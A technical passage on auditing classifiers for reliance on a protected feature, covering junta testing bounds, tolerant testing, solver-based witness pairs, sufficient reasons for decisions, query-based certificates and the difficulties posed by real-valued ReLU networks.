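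(1/ε)·(√(2^k · log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k)),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n.

The square root comes from the birthday problem, in which a fairly small group of people is likely to include two with the same birthday. A set of k yes/no features has 2^k combinations of values, so if the features are uniformly random, about √(2^k) records are enough to make it likely that two match on all k features. Without such a match, the auditor cannot rule out the set. The term log C(n,k) appears because the algorithm must rule out every wrong set, so its chance of failing on any one of them must be very small.

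Beretta and colleagues also prove that no other method can reduce the sample size by more than a constant factor. If the sample is too small, the decisions of a randomly chosen k-junta look like coin flips, but a classifier that actually decided by coin flips would be far from every k-junta.

The same number of records is necessary and sufficient to find k features that predict the decisions with an error below ε, assuming that the classifier is a k-junta, even though checking whether such features exist seems easier than finding them. Checking is easier for some other properties. For example, a tester can check whether a function outputs yes on at most k inputs using fewer samples than the corresponding algorithm that looks for a consistent function, because the tester relies on statistical evidence and doesn't need proof that no such function fits. Beretta and colleagues show that testing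 has no similar advantage for juntas. A college with too few records to find which five features matter therefore also has too few to test whether only five do.

Finding the features still takes fewer records than learning the whole rule, which takes about (1/ε)·(2^k + log C(n,k)). The next table compares the requirements for n = 100 and ε = 0.05. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out constants, so the figures are only for comparison and are not actual numbers of queries.

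| Access | Formula | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive queries | k log k + k/ε | 108 | 460 |
| Queries fixed in advance | k^(3/2)/ε | 224 | 1,789 |
| Adaptive queries and records from an unknown population | (k/ε)·log(k/ε) | 461 | 2,397 |
| Queries fixed in advance and records from an unknown population | 2^k/ε | 640 | 21 million |
| Records only, to test or to find the features | (1/ε)(√(2^k log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k)) | 845 | 142,000 |
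| Records only, to learn the whole rule | (1/ε)(2^k + log C(n,k)) | 1,003 | 21 million |

For k = 5 relevant features, an auditor who has only records needs about eight times as many records as an auditor with adaptive access needs queries. For k = 20, the ratio is about 310. Once k is large, each additional relevant feature multiplies the number of records needed by roughly √2. The total number of features, n, has much less effect. With k = 20, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of records needed only from 142,000 to about 202,000.

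Computing time is another obstacle. A computer can check all of the about 75 million sets of five features among 100, but not the about 5 × 10^20 sets of 20. Beretta and colleagues note that, under a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm that works for every population can take far fewer than n^k steps, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the set.

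### Classifiers that rarely say yes

Suppose a college awards a bursary only to applicants who meet ten separate conditions, one of which is R. With uniform inputs, the rule awards a bursary to one applicant in 1,024. The rule "nobody gets a bursary" uses no features and differs from the college's rule on less than 0.1 per cent of inputs. A standard tester with ε = 0.05 may therefore accept the claim that the college's rule uses no features.

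Relative-error testing solves this by dividing the number of disagreements by the number of inputs that the classifier accepts. Any rule that ignores at least one of the ten conditions disagrees with the bursary rule on at least as many inputs as the bursary rule accepts, so its relative distance is at least 1. A relative-error tester with k = 9 must therefore reject the bursary rule at any ε below 1.

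Random queries would rarely find an accepted input, so the tester also receives random examples of accepted inputs. Chen and colleagues show that about (k/ε)·log(k/ε) queries and examples are enough under relative error, while the best method known before needed about 2^k/ε. They also show that about k²/ε queries and examples are enough to test whether a classifier is equivalent to a decision tree of size k.

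The examples must be drawn uniformly at random from all the inputs the classifier accepts. A list of past bursary holders does not qualify, because real applicants are not uniformly distributed. The owner would have to generate the examples, and the auditor would need some way to check them.

### Tolerant testing

Suppose a college's software uses only five features, except in special cases that affect 1 per cent of inputs. A standard tester with k = 5 can reject it after finding a sixth feature in one of those cases. If the college claims only that five features explain nearly all decisions, the auditor needs a tolerant tester. A tolerant tester must accept every classifier that is within ε₁ of some k-junta and reject every classifier that is at least ε₂ from every k-junta. This is essentially the same problem as estimating a classifier's distance to the nearest k-junta.

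If the college names its five features, tolerant testing is easy, because the auditor only has to estimate the redraw rate of the other features. If the classifier is within 0.01 of a function of the five named features, this rate is at most 0.02. If the classifier is at least 0.05 from every such function, the rate is at least 0.05. An auditor who redraws the other features in 500 random applicants and rejects after 17 or more changes has less than a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

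The problem is much harder when nobody names the features. A standard tester can stop as soon as it finds k + 1 relevant features, but a tolerant tester has to determine whether any set of k features explains enough of the decisions.

*Junta-Correlation is Testable* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2019) gave the first tolerant tester that works for any ε₁ < ε₂ below 1/2 with a number of queries independent of n. Earlier methods required ε₂ to be at least 16 times ε₁, so they could not distinguish a distance of 0.05 from 0.1. The new tester simulates access to the influential features without identifying them, then searches for the best-fitting k-junta. The number of queries it makes is about 2^k times a power of k and a power of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁).

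The tester describes the best k-junta but does not identify the features it uses. De and colleagues point out that identifying them takes more queries as n grows, even when there are no exceptions. The growth is slow. Each answer is yes or no, so distinguishing all 75 million sets of five features among 100 takes at least 27 queries.

Later testers need fewer queries. For a fixed difference between ε₁ and ε₂, *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) reduced the exponent from k to roughly √k. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) reduced it to roughly k^(1/3) with an adaptive tester. Testers that fix their queries in advance need an exponent of roughly √k, so adaptive testers provably need fewer queries. These formulas omit logarithmic factors in the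 exponent, so the number of queries for a particular k is hard to estimate.

In *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, Tal and Yuan (2026) report that the best general lower bound on the number of queries an adaptive tester needs is about k^(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))), which is only a fixed power of k when ε₂ − ε₁ is fixed. Even for ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has found an adaptive tester whose query count has an exponent substantially below k^(1/3), or proved that a fixed power of k is not enough. Tal and Yuan prove that some cases with both distances close to 1/2 require at least about k^(log k) ordinary queries, while a quantum tester needs only a fixed power of k. However, an auditor could use a quantum tester only if the classifier ran on a quantum computer.

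Another option is to reject only classifiers that are far from every junta with a larger number of features. The method of Iyer and colleagues then needs a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/(ε₂ − ε₁), but the larger number of features grows as k/(ε₂ − ε₁)². For k = 5 and a difference of 0.05, this is 2,000 features, ignoring constant factors. A classifier with 100 features can't depend on more than 2,000, so the test would give no information about it. An earlier method, which De and colleagues describe, sets the larger number at 4k but requires ε₂ to be 16 times ε₁. For k = 5, it can distinguish classifiers within 0.01 of a 5-junta from those at least 0.16 away from every 20-junta.

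### What a pass means for one feature

If a classifier passes a standard test with k = 5 and ε = 0.05, the auditor has evidence that some rule using five features gives the same decision on at least 95 per cent of inputs. The classifier's decision may still depend on R for some of the remaining inputs. The test can miss reliance on R that affects less than a share ε of inputs.

For example, the larger admissions classifier, with its 29 alternative conditions, will almost certainly pass as a 1-junta, because once a tester has found E, the chance of a changed decision is about one in 537 million per round.

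An auditor can learn more by recording what the tester finds. If each feature is its own group, every feature on the list has a witness pair, so if R is on the list, the classifier depends on it. If R is not on the list, the rounds since the last discovery serve as a redraw test of all the unlisted features together. With k = 5, after 125 rounds in a row without a change, the auditor can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that these features have a redraw rate below 5 per cent. That is more than the 90 pairs needed for a set named in advance, because the list can change up to five times and each version could pass by luck.

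A set's redraw rate is at least as high as that of any feature in it, so this result also limits R's influence to less than 10 per cent. If flipping R in 125 random applicants never changes the classifier's output, the limit tightens to about 3.6 per cent. Group tests are useful for checking many features at once, but an auditor concerned only about R would do better to test R directly.

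## Exact answers from the model's internals

Query tests leave some chance of error unless the auditor knows a bound on the degree or can try every input. An auditor with white-box access can often get an exact answer without either, by reasoning about all inputs at once.

### Searching for a witness pair with a solver

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds yes/no values that make it true or proves that there are none. To test R, the auditor gives the solver a formula containing two copies of the model. The copies share every feature except R, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the formula requires their decisions to differ. Any solution is a witness pair. If there is no solution, R is not relevant.

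In the admissions classifier, the copy with R = 1 reduces to E, and the copy with R = 0 reduces to E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W). Suppose the solver first looks for an applicant whom the R = 1 copy admits and the R = 0 copy rejects. It then has to satisfy four conditions:

- E
- ¬E ∨ F
- ¬E ∨ ¬G
- ¬E ∨ ¬W

The first condition forces E = 1, and the others then force F = 1, G = 0 and W = 0, so the solver finds the only witness pair for R without guessing. For the version without the hometown condition, both copies are the same, so the R = 1 copy adds the condition ¬F ∨ G ∨ W. The forced values violate it, which proves that no witness pair exists. Swapping the two copies gives the same result.

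On larger models, the solver soon runs out of forced values. It then guesses a value and follows the consequences. Whenever a guess fails, it records a new condition that keeps it from repeating the same failed guess.

This method works equally well however rarely a feature matters. In the larger admissions classifier, which has 29 alternative conditions, R matters in only one pair in 537 million, but the solver finds that pair by the same chain of forced values.

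### Why the search can be hard

To test whether any input satisfies a formula, someone could build a classifier that outputs yes exactly when the formula is true and R = 1. R is relevant to this classifier if and only if some input satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding relevant features in every model would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

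Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, connect checking whether a model uses a feature to checking whether two models always agree. A model does not use R exactly when setting R to 0 or 1 gives the same decision, whatever the values of the other features. Conversely, an auditor can join two models with a new feature that selects which one decides. The two models always agree exactly when the joined model does not use this feature. Software that checks whether a feature is used can therefore also check whether an update has changed any of a classifier's decisions.

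The difficulty of the problem depends on the form of the model. One common form is a list of rules that says yes if an applicant satisfies every condition in at least one rule. The admissions classifier takes this form with four rules: E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G, E ∧ W and E ∧ R. For such lists, proving that a feature is unused is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on all of them. (Capdevielle and Cifuentes apply this label to the question of whether a feature is used. But a witness pair is a short proof that it is, so the label belongs to the opposite claim.)

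### Models that are easy to check

For a decision tree, the auditor fixes R at 0 to get one tree and at 1 to get another, then compares each leaf of the first with each leaf of the second that gives the opposite decision. If the paths to two such leaves do not require conflicting values of any feature, some applicant follows both, so R is relevant. A tree with 1,000 leaves requires at most a million comparisons.

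The method also works for numerical features. If a tree compares GPA with 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, it treats all GPAs between two neighbouring thresholds alike, so GPA effectively has four values.

An ordered decision diagram resembles a tree, except that paths can rejoin and every path reads the features in the same order. Reducing the diagram merges parts that make the same decisions and removes any node whose two branches lead to the same node. R is relevant exactly when the reduced diagram still has a node for R. The two branches of such a node lead to different decisions for some values of the later features, and those values, together with the path to the node, give a witness pair. The reduced diagram of the admissions classifier has five nodes, one for each feature, and removing the hometown condition leaves four.

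The hard part is building the diagram, which can be far larger than the original model. Suppose a college divides 60 courses into 30 pairs and admits anyone who chose both courses in a pair. A diagram that checks the two courses of each pair one after the other needs 60 nodes. If it instead checks the first course of every pair before any of the second courses, it must distinguish every possible selection of first courses, which takes more than a billion nodes.

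In a free decision diagram, different paths can read the features in different orders, but no path reads a feature twice. According to Capdevielle and Cifuentes, nobody knows whether a fast exact test exists for all such diagrams. A fast randomized test does exist, based on a method for comparing two free diagrams that Manuel Blum, Ashok Chandra and Mark Wegman published in 1980.

This test uses the model's polynomial. At a node that reads x, the polynomial is (1 − x) times the polynomial of the 0 branch plus x times that of the 1 branch, so the auditor can evaluate it at any numbers, not only 0 and 1. The auditor picks a large prime p, gives every feature except R a random whole number from 0 to p − 1, and evaluates the polynomial modulo p with R = 0 and again with R = 1. If R is unused, the two results are always equal. If R is relevant, they are equal with probability at most (n − 1)/p,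 however small R's influence is. With 100 features and p near a billion, this bound is about one in ten million.

An auditor can also easily check whether a feature matters in a score that adds up whole-number points. The admissions classifier is equivalent to a score that gives four points for passing the exam and one point for meeting each of the other four conditions, with a pass mark of five. R matters only if the other features can total exactly four points, which happens when an applicant passes the exam and meets none of the other three conditions. If the exam were worth five points, the other features could never total four, so R would be irrelevant even though it still earned a point. With 50 features worth at most 100 points each, the auditor has only about 5,000 possible totals to check.

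### Counting the inputs where a feature matters

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature "useful" if it is relevant in the sense used so far, because they reserve "relevant" for features that appear in a sufficient reason for a particular decision. They also propose scoring a feature's usefulness by counting the inputs where changing only that feature can change the decision. For yes/no features, this score is the influence multiplied by the total number of inputs. In the admissions classifier, E scores 30 and the other four features score 2 each.

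To calculate the score for R, the auditor counts the inputs that the model accepts whatever the value of R (14) and those that it rejects whatever the value of R (16). Subtracting both counts from the total of 32 leaves 2. For a decision tree with yes/no features, the calculation takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size.

The researchers tested the score on decision trees trained on three public datasets, which covered Californian house prices, bicycle rentals and adults' incomes. They divided numerical features into three, four, five or six ranges and trained 20 trees for each setting. The trees' average accuracy was between 79 and 85 per cent. They judged the rankings against other people's analyses of the datasets.

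The top feature was usually the expected one, such as median income for house prices and hour of the day for bicycle rentals. Some results depended on the number of ranges. With three ranges, average household occupancy ranked second for house prices, probably because such coarse ranges of latitude and longitude could not pick out wealthy areas. In the bicycle data, the scores for temperature and perceived temperature varied a lot between trees, probably because some trees used one and some used the other.

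Capdevielle and Cifuentes also compared the rankings with those from SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. The table shows how many features the two rankings had in common, averaged over 20 trees with six ranges.

| Dataset | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Bicycle rentals | 1 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Incomes | 0 | 2.85 | 3.7 | 6.25 |

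For incomes, SHAP always put family relationship first, while the usefulness score put capital gains first.

All the experiments took less than ten minutes on a laptop, so the score is practical for trees of this size. The experiments are weaker evidence that its rankings are correct, because the reports describe which features help to predict the outcome, and a particular tree may rely on others. The score also gives every combination of values equal weight, including combinations that never occur. For an exact audit, the ranking matters less than whether the score is zero, because any score above zero proves that a tree uses the feature. This applies even to the lowest-ranked features, which included race in the income data.

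### Computing the reasons for one decision

Greg, an applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's paper, passed the exam, has applied before, has a low GPA and has work experience. Suppose he also comes from a rich hometown. The admissions classifier admits him.

For a decision tree, an auditor can find the sufficient reasons by looking at the paths that lead to the opposite decision. A tree that reads E, F, G, W and R in that order, stopping as soon as the decision is certain, has two paths to rejection. One requires E = 0, and Greg differs from it only in E. The other requires E = F = 1 and G = W = R = 0, and Greg differs from it in F, W and R. A sufficient reason must block both paths without containing an unnecessary feature. There are three:

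- Greg passed the exam and has applied before.
- Greg passed the exam and has work experience.
- Greg passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that this approach also works for trees with numerical features. The time it takes to find every feature that appears in at least one sufficient reason is proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size. Some related questions are hard even for trees. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether any single sufficient reason contains all the features in a given set, such as sex and hometown.

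### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. By the theorem of Darwiche and Hirth mentioned earlier, this is the case exactly when every sufficient reason for the decision contains a protected feature.

If at least one sufficient reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the applicant's unprotected features cannot guarantee the decision by themselves, because if they did, some sufficient reason would contain only unprotected features. Some change to the protected features must therefore reverse the decision.

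Greg's admission is unbiased because his first two reasons don't mention hometown. His third reason includes R (rich hometown), which proves that the classifier is biased. A sufficient reason no longer guarantees the decision if any part is removed, so passing the exam doesn't guarantee admission without R. There must therefore be an applicant who passed the exam but was rejected. This applicant can't come from a rich hometown, because passing the exam and coming from a rich hometown together guarantee admission. Changing only this applicant's hometown reverses the decision, so the applicants before and after the change are the witness pair.

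Darwiche and Hirth also use reasons to answer "even if" questions. The classifier would still admit Susan, the first-time applicant with a high GPA, even if her GPA were low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Changing only her hometown would not reverse the decision, because passing the exam and having a high GPA are enough, but it would reverse the decision if her GPA were low.

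Another of their classifiers gives rich hometowns a larger role. It admits an applicant who meets any of these conditions:

- passed the exam, is applying for the first time, and has a high GPA or work experience
- passed the exam, has applied before, and comes from a rich hometown
- has a high GPA and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown

Three applicants, Scott, Robin and April, all passed the exam and have both a high GPA and work experience. This classifier admits all three.

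| Applicant | First application? | Rich hometown? | Sufficient reasons | Decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | No | Yes | EGR, EWR, E¬FR, GWR | Yes |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | EFG, EFW, EGR, EWR, GWR | No |
| April | Yes | No | EFG, EFW | No |

The reasons for Robin's decision prove that the classifier is biased, even though the decision itself is not. None of the reasons for April's decision include hometown, so an auditor who looked only at her case would find no evidence of bias and could not tell whether the classifier is biased in other cases.

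### Avoiding a list of every reason

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by computing one formula, the complete reason, which combines them all. For Greg, the complete reason is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ R).

The method starts from an ordered decision diagram or a similar circuit. For a rejected applicant, it starts from a circuit for rejection. A node for feature X returns yes in two cases: X = 1 and the 1 branch returns yes, or X = 0 and the 0 branch returns yes. The method adds a third case, in which both branches return yes, because X then makes no difference. It then deletes every condition that the applicant does not meet. The whole calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

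To check a decision for bias, the auditor replaces every condition on an unprotected feature with "true". Greg's formula becomes true whatever his hometown, so his decision is unbiased. For the admitted applicant in the witness pair, the complete reason E ∧ R becomes R, which is not always true, so that decision is biased.

With one protected yes/no feature, flipping it and querying the classifier again is simpler than using the formula. The formula helps when there are many protected features, because trying every combination of 20 takes about a million queries, while the formula takes only one pass.

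### Finding certificates by queries alone

An auditor without white-box access can still find certificates for some models. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study how many queries this takes when the classifier has certificate complexity at most k.

The easiest case is a monotone classifier. The admissions classifier is monotone if the college records P, "has applied before", instead of F. To check whether a set of Greg's favourable features guarantees his admission, the auditor sets all other features to 0 and queries the classifier once. If the classifier admits this hypothetical applicant, it also admits everyone else with those features, because it is monotone.

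A method by Dana Angluin removes features one at a time. Greg's favourable features are E, P, W and R.

| Features set to 1 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P, W, R | Reject | Keep E |
| E, W, R | Admit | Drop P |
| E, R | Admit | Drop W |
| E | Reject | Keep R |

The result is the sufficient reason "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". The last two queries are also the witness pair for R, so the auditor has proved by queries alone that the classifier uses hometown. If the auditor had tried to drop R first, they would have found a different reason and missed this evidence.

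Angluin's method needs at most n queries. Blanc and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible for any method that starts with the applicant and makes each new query by changing one feature of an earlier one. Their algorithm doesn't work this way and needs only about k⁸·log n queries.

The algorithm first looks for a certificate for some applicant, no matter which. It considers random applicants whose features each equal 1 with probability p, and estimates the value of p at which the classifier admits half of them. If this value is at least 1/2, it sets the most influential feature to 0, and otherwise to 1. It repeats this step until the decision no longer depends on the remaining features. Each step moves the estimated value of p by at least about 1/k³, so the process ends after about k³ steps.

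In the monotone admissions classifier, the halfway value is about 0.53 and E has the most influence. Setting E to 0 guarantees rejection, so E is a certificate for rejected applicants. The algorithm then restores E to Greg's actual value, 1, and starts again. The remaining rule admits anyone who meets one of the other four conditions, and its halfway value is about 0.16. Setting R to 1, for example, guarantees admission. Greg's R is 1, so E and R form a certificate for him.

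Every certificate for admission shares a feature with every certificate for rejection, so each such round reduces the number of features needed for one of the two decisions, and at most about 2k rounds are necessary. Angluin's method then removes any unnecessary features from the result.

This is a large theoretical improvement, but it helps only with models that have very many features. For k = 4, k⁸ is 65,536, so if we ignore constants, the new algorithm uses fewer queries only when there are more than about 1.3 million features. Blanc and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about k·log n queries.

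Without monotonicity, the number of queries grows exponentially with k. About 2^k·k·log n random examples are enough, and any method needs at least about 2^k + k·log n queries. The auditor lists every set of k features and discards a set if some example matches the applicant on all of them but receives a different decision. With 100 features and k = 4, 307 random examples leave at most a 1 per cent chance that a wrong set remains. For k = 10, about 36,000 examples are enough, but the auditor must check 17 trillion sets.

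A surviving set may include unnecessary features that bring its size up to k, so finding R in it does not prove that the classifier uses R. Proving that requires finding R in a sufficient reason, a set from which no feature can be dropped.

An auditor who has only random examples still needs at least about 2^k of them, so monotonicity does not help much in that case. The more efficient methods require both monotonicity and the ability to choose queries.

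### Certificates that hold only with high probability

Certificates can be long, so some explanation methods instead use a set of features that keeps the decision the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. Blanc and colleagues credit Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with first proposing these approximate certificates, under the name "anchors", to explain machine learning models.

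Allowing exceptions makes the search harder in the worst case. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that deciding whether such a set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Problems in this class combine a search over many candidates with a count of a huge number of cases for each one. The auditor needs to count exceptions here because a single one no longer rules out a candidate, as it would for an ordinary certificate.

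Sampling can estimate this number for a given set, and the problem becomes easier if borderline cases do not matter. Even then, Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, for any fixed α above 0. When α is small, this factor is almost n, so the result rules out even very weak guarantees.

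These sets can also omit the feature under audit even when the decision depends on it. In the admissions classifier, passing the exam leads to admission for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other features, so at δ = 0.9, E alone is an acceptable explanation for every admitted applicant, including the one whose admission depends on R. An auditor who applied Darwiche and Hirth's test to this explanation would wrongly call that decision unbiased.

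### Checking a known certificate

After one person obtains a certificate, another may want to check it against an applicant's file. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, define such a task. The checker knows the classifier and one reference applicant, and reads the features of a new file one at a time. The checker must accept if the file matches the reference applicant in every feature, and reject if the classifier would decide it differently from the reference applicant. Otherwise, either answer is allowed.

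For Greg, the checker can read E and R and accept if both equal 1. The reference applicant who requires the most features is the rejected one who passed the exam, for whom the checker has to read F, G, W and R. Kayal and colleagues prove that the number of features the checker must read in the worst case equals the certificate complexity, which is 4 here. Choosing at random which features to read does not reduce the average number needed in the worst case, unless the checker is allowed to give a wrong answer sometimes.

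They also define a certification degree. Each reference applicant is assigned the lowest-degree polynomial that equals 1 for that applicant, equals 0 for everyone with the opposite decision, and stays between 0 and 1 on all yes/no inputs. The certification degree is the highest degree among these polynomials. The admissions classifier has a certification degree of 4 and an ordinary degree of 5. Certificate complexity is at most a constant times the cube of the certification degree, so every decision of a classifier with low certification degree has a short certificate.

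Much of the paper concerns quantum algorithms. Its results help an auditor plan how much of a file to inspect, but they do not make certificates easier to find, because they assume the checker already knows the classifier.

### Choosing a method

| Model | Does it use R at all? | Why did it make this decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Compare leaves with R = 0 and R = 1 | Block every path to the opposite decision |
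| Reduced ordered diagram | Look for a node for R | Calculate the complete reason |
| Free decision diagram | Evaluate the polynomial at random numbers | Calculate the complete reason |
| Score with whole-number points | List the totals that the other features can reach | Use Angluin's method |
| List of rules, logical formula or vote over many trees | Use a satisfiability solver | Use a solver to test which features can be dropped |
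| Monotone model with hidden internals | Look for R in sufficient reasons, which can prove use but not non-use | Use Angluin's method |

For a points-based score, the auditor first recodes each feature so that 1 is the value that earns more points. This makes the model monotone. Networks with real-valued inputs need other verification programs.

### When not to trust a result

The auditor can easily check a witness pair by submitting both applicants to the software that makes the real decisions. If the software gives them the same decision, the formula does not describe the software correctly. A result of "no witness pair" needs more scrutiny.

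A solver that runs out of time has proved nothing, so the auditor should not report a timeout as "no witness pair". Many solvers can output a proof that a separate program can check. Checking the proof protects against errors in the solver, but not in the formula.

One such error is including contradictory conditions. Suppose the auditor limits the search to possible applicants but accidentally requires each application to have two different months. No applicant can meet this requirement, so the solver will report that every feature is unused. Testing a feature known to matter, such as E, would reveal the mistake.

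Another error is to let the two copies of the model share a feature that the software calculates from R, such as one that combines hometown and GPA. The solver then holds part of R's effect fixed and may miss a witness pair. Each copy must calculate such features separately, so the formula should start from the original application and include every step up to the final decision.

Lists of sufficient reasons can be incomplete. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some algorithms find only enough reasons to reproduce the classifier's decisions. For example, the reasons "first-time applicant with a high GPA" and "previous applicant with work experience" are enough to reproduce the rule F·G + (1−F)·W. But if a first-time applicant has both a high GPA and work experience, those two facts together are also a sufficient reason. If first-time status (F) were protected, an auditor who saw only the first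 reason would wrongly call this decision biased.

With the same rule, an auditor who wrongly assumes that the model is monotone can get a false certificate. For this applicant, Angluin's method can drop F and then G, and report that work experience alone guarantees admission. A single query can expose the error, because the model would reject a first-time applicant with work experience but a low GPA. Before relying on a certificate from this method, the auditor should keep the certificate's features fixed, give the others random values, and check that the decision never changes.

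## What fails for real-valued neural networks, and what can replace it

The guarantees so far mostly concern classifiers with yes/no features and yes/no outputs. A neural network usually takes numbers, such as a GPA of 3.42, and calculates a score, which the software compares with a threshold. These differences cause three problems. Low degree no longer limits how many features a score can depend on, a threshold can turn a low-degree score into a high-degree decision, and a network can depend on a feature only in a region of inputs too small for random tests to find.

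### Scores instead of decisions

A score can have degree 1 and still depend on every feature, as in the earlier example of adding up points. Requiring the score to stay between 0 and 1 does not restore the limit, because the average of n yes/no features always stays in that range and still depends on all n. Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, uses this example and measures a feature's influence as the average size of the change in the score when the feature flips. Each feature in the average has influence 1/n, so the total influence is 1 for any n.

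The random flip test still works on scores, but the changes it must detect can be tiny. If the score is the average of 1,000 features, flipping one feature changes it by 0.001. If the owner rounds scores to two decimal places, the auditor sees a change in only about one pair of inputs in ten.

For scores between 0 and 1, low degree does limit how many features can have a large effect. Filmus, Hatami, Keller and Lifshitz showed that the average changes caused by the features add up to at most d², where d is the degree; the result appears in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). At degree 3, at most 90 features can each change the score by 0.1 or more on average.

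A similar limit holds at each input. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) describes fractional certificates, which give each feature a bound at that input. Changing any set of features changes the score by no more than the sum of their bounds. For the average, a bound of 1/n for each feature is enough. For other functions, bounds that total at most about 2.47·d² always exist.

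| At degree d | Yes/no decision | Score between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | At most d·2^(d−1) | No limit |
| Share of pairs in which a relevant feature changes the output | At least 2^(1−d) | At least 2^(1−d), but the changes can be tiny |
| Features that change the output by t or more on average | At most d/t | At most d²/t |
| Features that can each change the output at one input | At most 0.82·d² + 1 | At most 2.47·d²/t that change it by t or more |

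Low degree also guarantees that at least one feature has some influence, unless the score is constant. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this guaranteed influence shrinks only polynomially as the degree rises, while the earlier general bounds shrank exponentially. Turturean proves the conjecture, showing that some feature has a mean squared effect of at least about 0.0025·V^(5/2)/d⁶, where V is the variance of the score and d is its degree. AI models produced the mathematics in this proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

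At degree 3, the guaranteed effect is only about one in nine million, even with the largest possible variance of 1/4. The theorem also does not identify which feature has this effect, so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether R matters.

A score of low degree d is also close to a function of relatively few features. Bhattacharya's *Random Restrictions of Bounded Low Degree Polynomials Are Juntas* cites a theorem of Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell which implies that about 2^(O(d))/ε² features are enough for a mean squared error of ε. As with decisions, the nearby function may ignore a feature that the score uses. For example, if the score is the average of 100 features, a constant score of 1/2 uses none of them and has a mean squared error of 0.0025.

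### What a threshold changes

Applying a threshold can raise the degree, as it can with the votes of several trees. The score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has degree 1, but the majority decision has degree 3.

A threshold can also hide a feature's effect on the score. Suppose x and A are yes/no features, the score is 2x + 0.5A − 1, and the decision is yes if the score is above 0.

| x | A | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
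| 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |

Feature A always changes the score but never the decision, so an auditor who relied on the weights would wrongly accuse the owner of basing decisions on A. The earlier rule that a feature matters to a linear classifier exactly when its weight is nonzero applies only when the other inputs can take any numerical value. If x could be 0.4, for example, the score would be −0.2 without A and 0.3 with it, so A would change the decision.

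Weights can also make a feature look less important than it is. Consider the score 10x − 10y + 0.01A − 0.005, with the same threshold of 0. If x and y are equal, their terms cancel and A alone determines the decision. All three features have influence 1/2, although A's weight is a thousand times smaller than the others.

An auditor who can see scores can use the distance to the threshold. Suppose R has a weight of 0.02 in an applicant's fractional certificate. If the applicant's score is 0.1 above the threshold, changing R alone cannot reverse the decision. If the score is only 0.001 above, the certificate does not rule out a reversal. Blanc and colleagues turn a certificate for the score into one for the decision by dividing every weight by the distance to the threshold, so certificates for borderline applicants have a large total weight.

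### Reliance in a narrow region

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the score is a linear function of the input within each one.

Such a network can confine its use of a feature to a very narrow region. Let g be an applicant's GPA on a scale from 0 to 1. Three ReLUs can produce a spike u that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between g = 0.5 and g = 0.500001. Another ReLU then calculates the score

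ReLU(u + R − 1).

The score is always 0 when R = 0 and equals u when R = 1. If the decision is yes for any score above 0, R changes it only for GPAs inside the spike, which covers one millionth of the range.

The probability that m random pairs all miss this region is (1 − 10^(−6))^m. This probability is 99.9 per cent after 1,000 pairs, 90 per cent after 100,000 and 37 per cent after a million. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 million pairs, and even that may not be enough in general, because the spike could be narrower.

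A region can have a tiny volume without being that thin. If R matters only when each of ten numerical features is in a particular quarter of its range, the region makes up 0.25^10 of all inputs, which is also about one millionth.

### What a bound on the slope buys

Limiting how steeply the score can change rules out very narrow spikes in the effect of R on the score. Suppose every numerical feature runs from 0 to 1, and changing them all by at most δ changes the score by at most 2δ. The spike above has a slope of two million, so it breaks this limit.

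The effect of R is the score with R = 1 minus the score with R = 0. Each score changes by at most 2δ, so their difference changes by at most 4δ. If R has an effect of more than 0.2 on some application, it also has some effect on every application whose numerical features are each within 0.05 of that one's. With k numerical features, these applications make up at least a fraction 0.05^k of the total, so sampling random pairs can find them.

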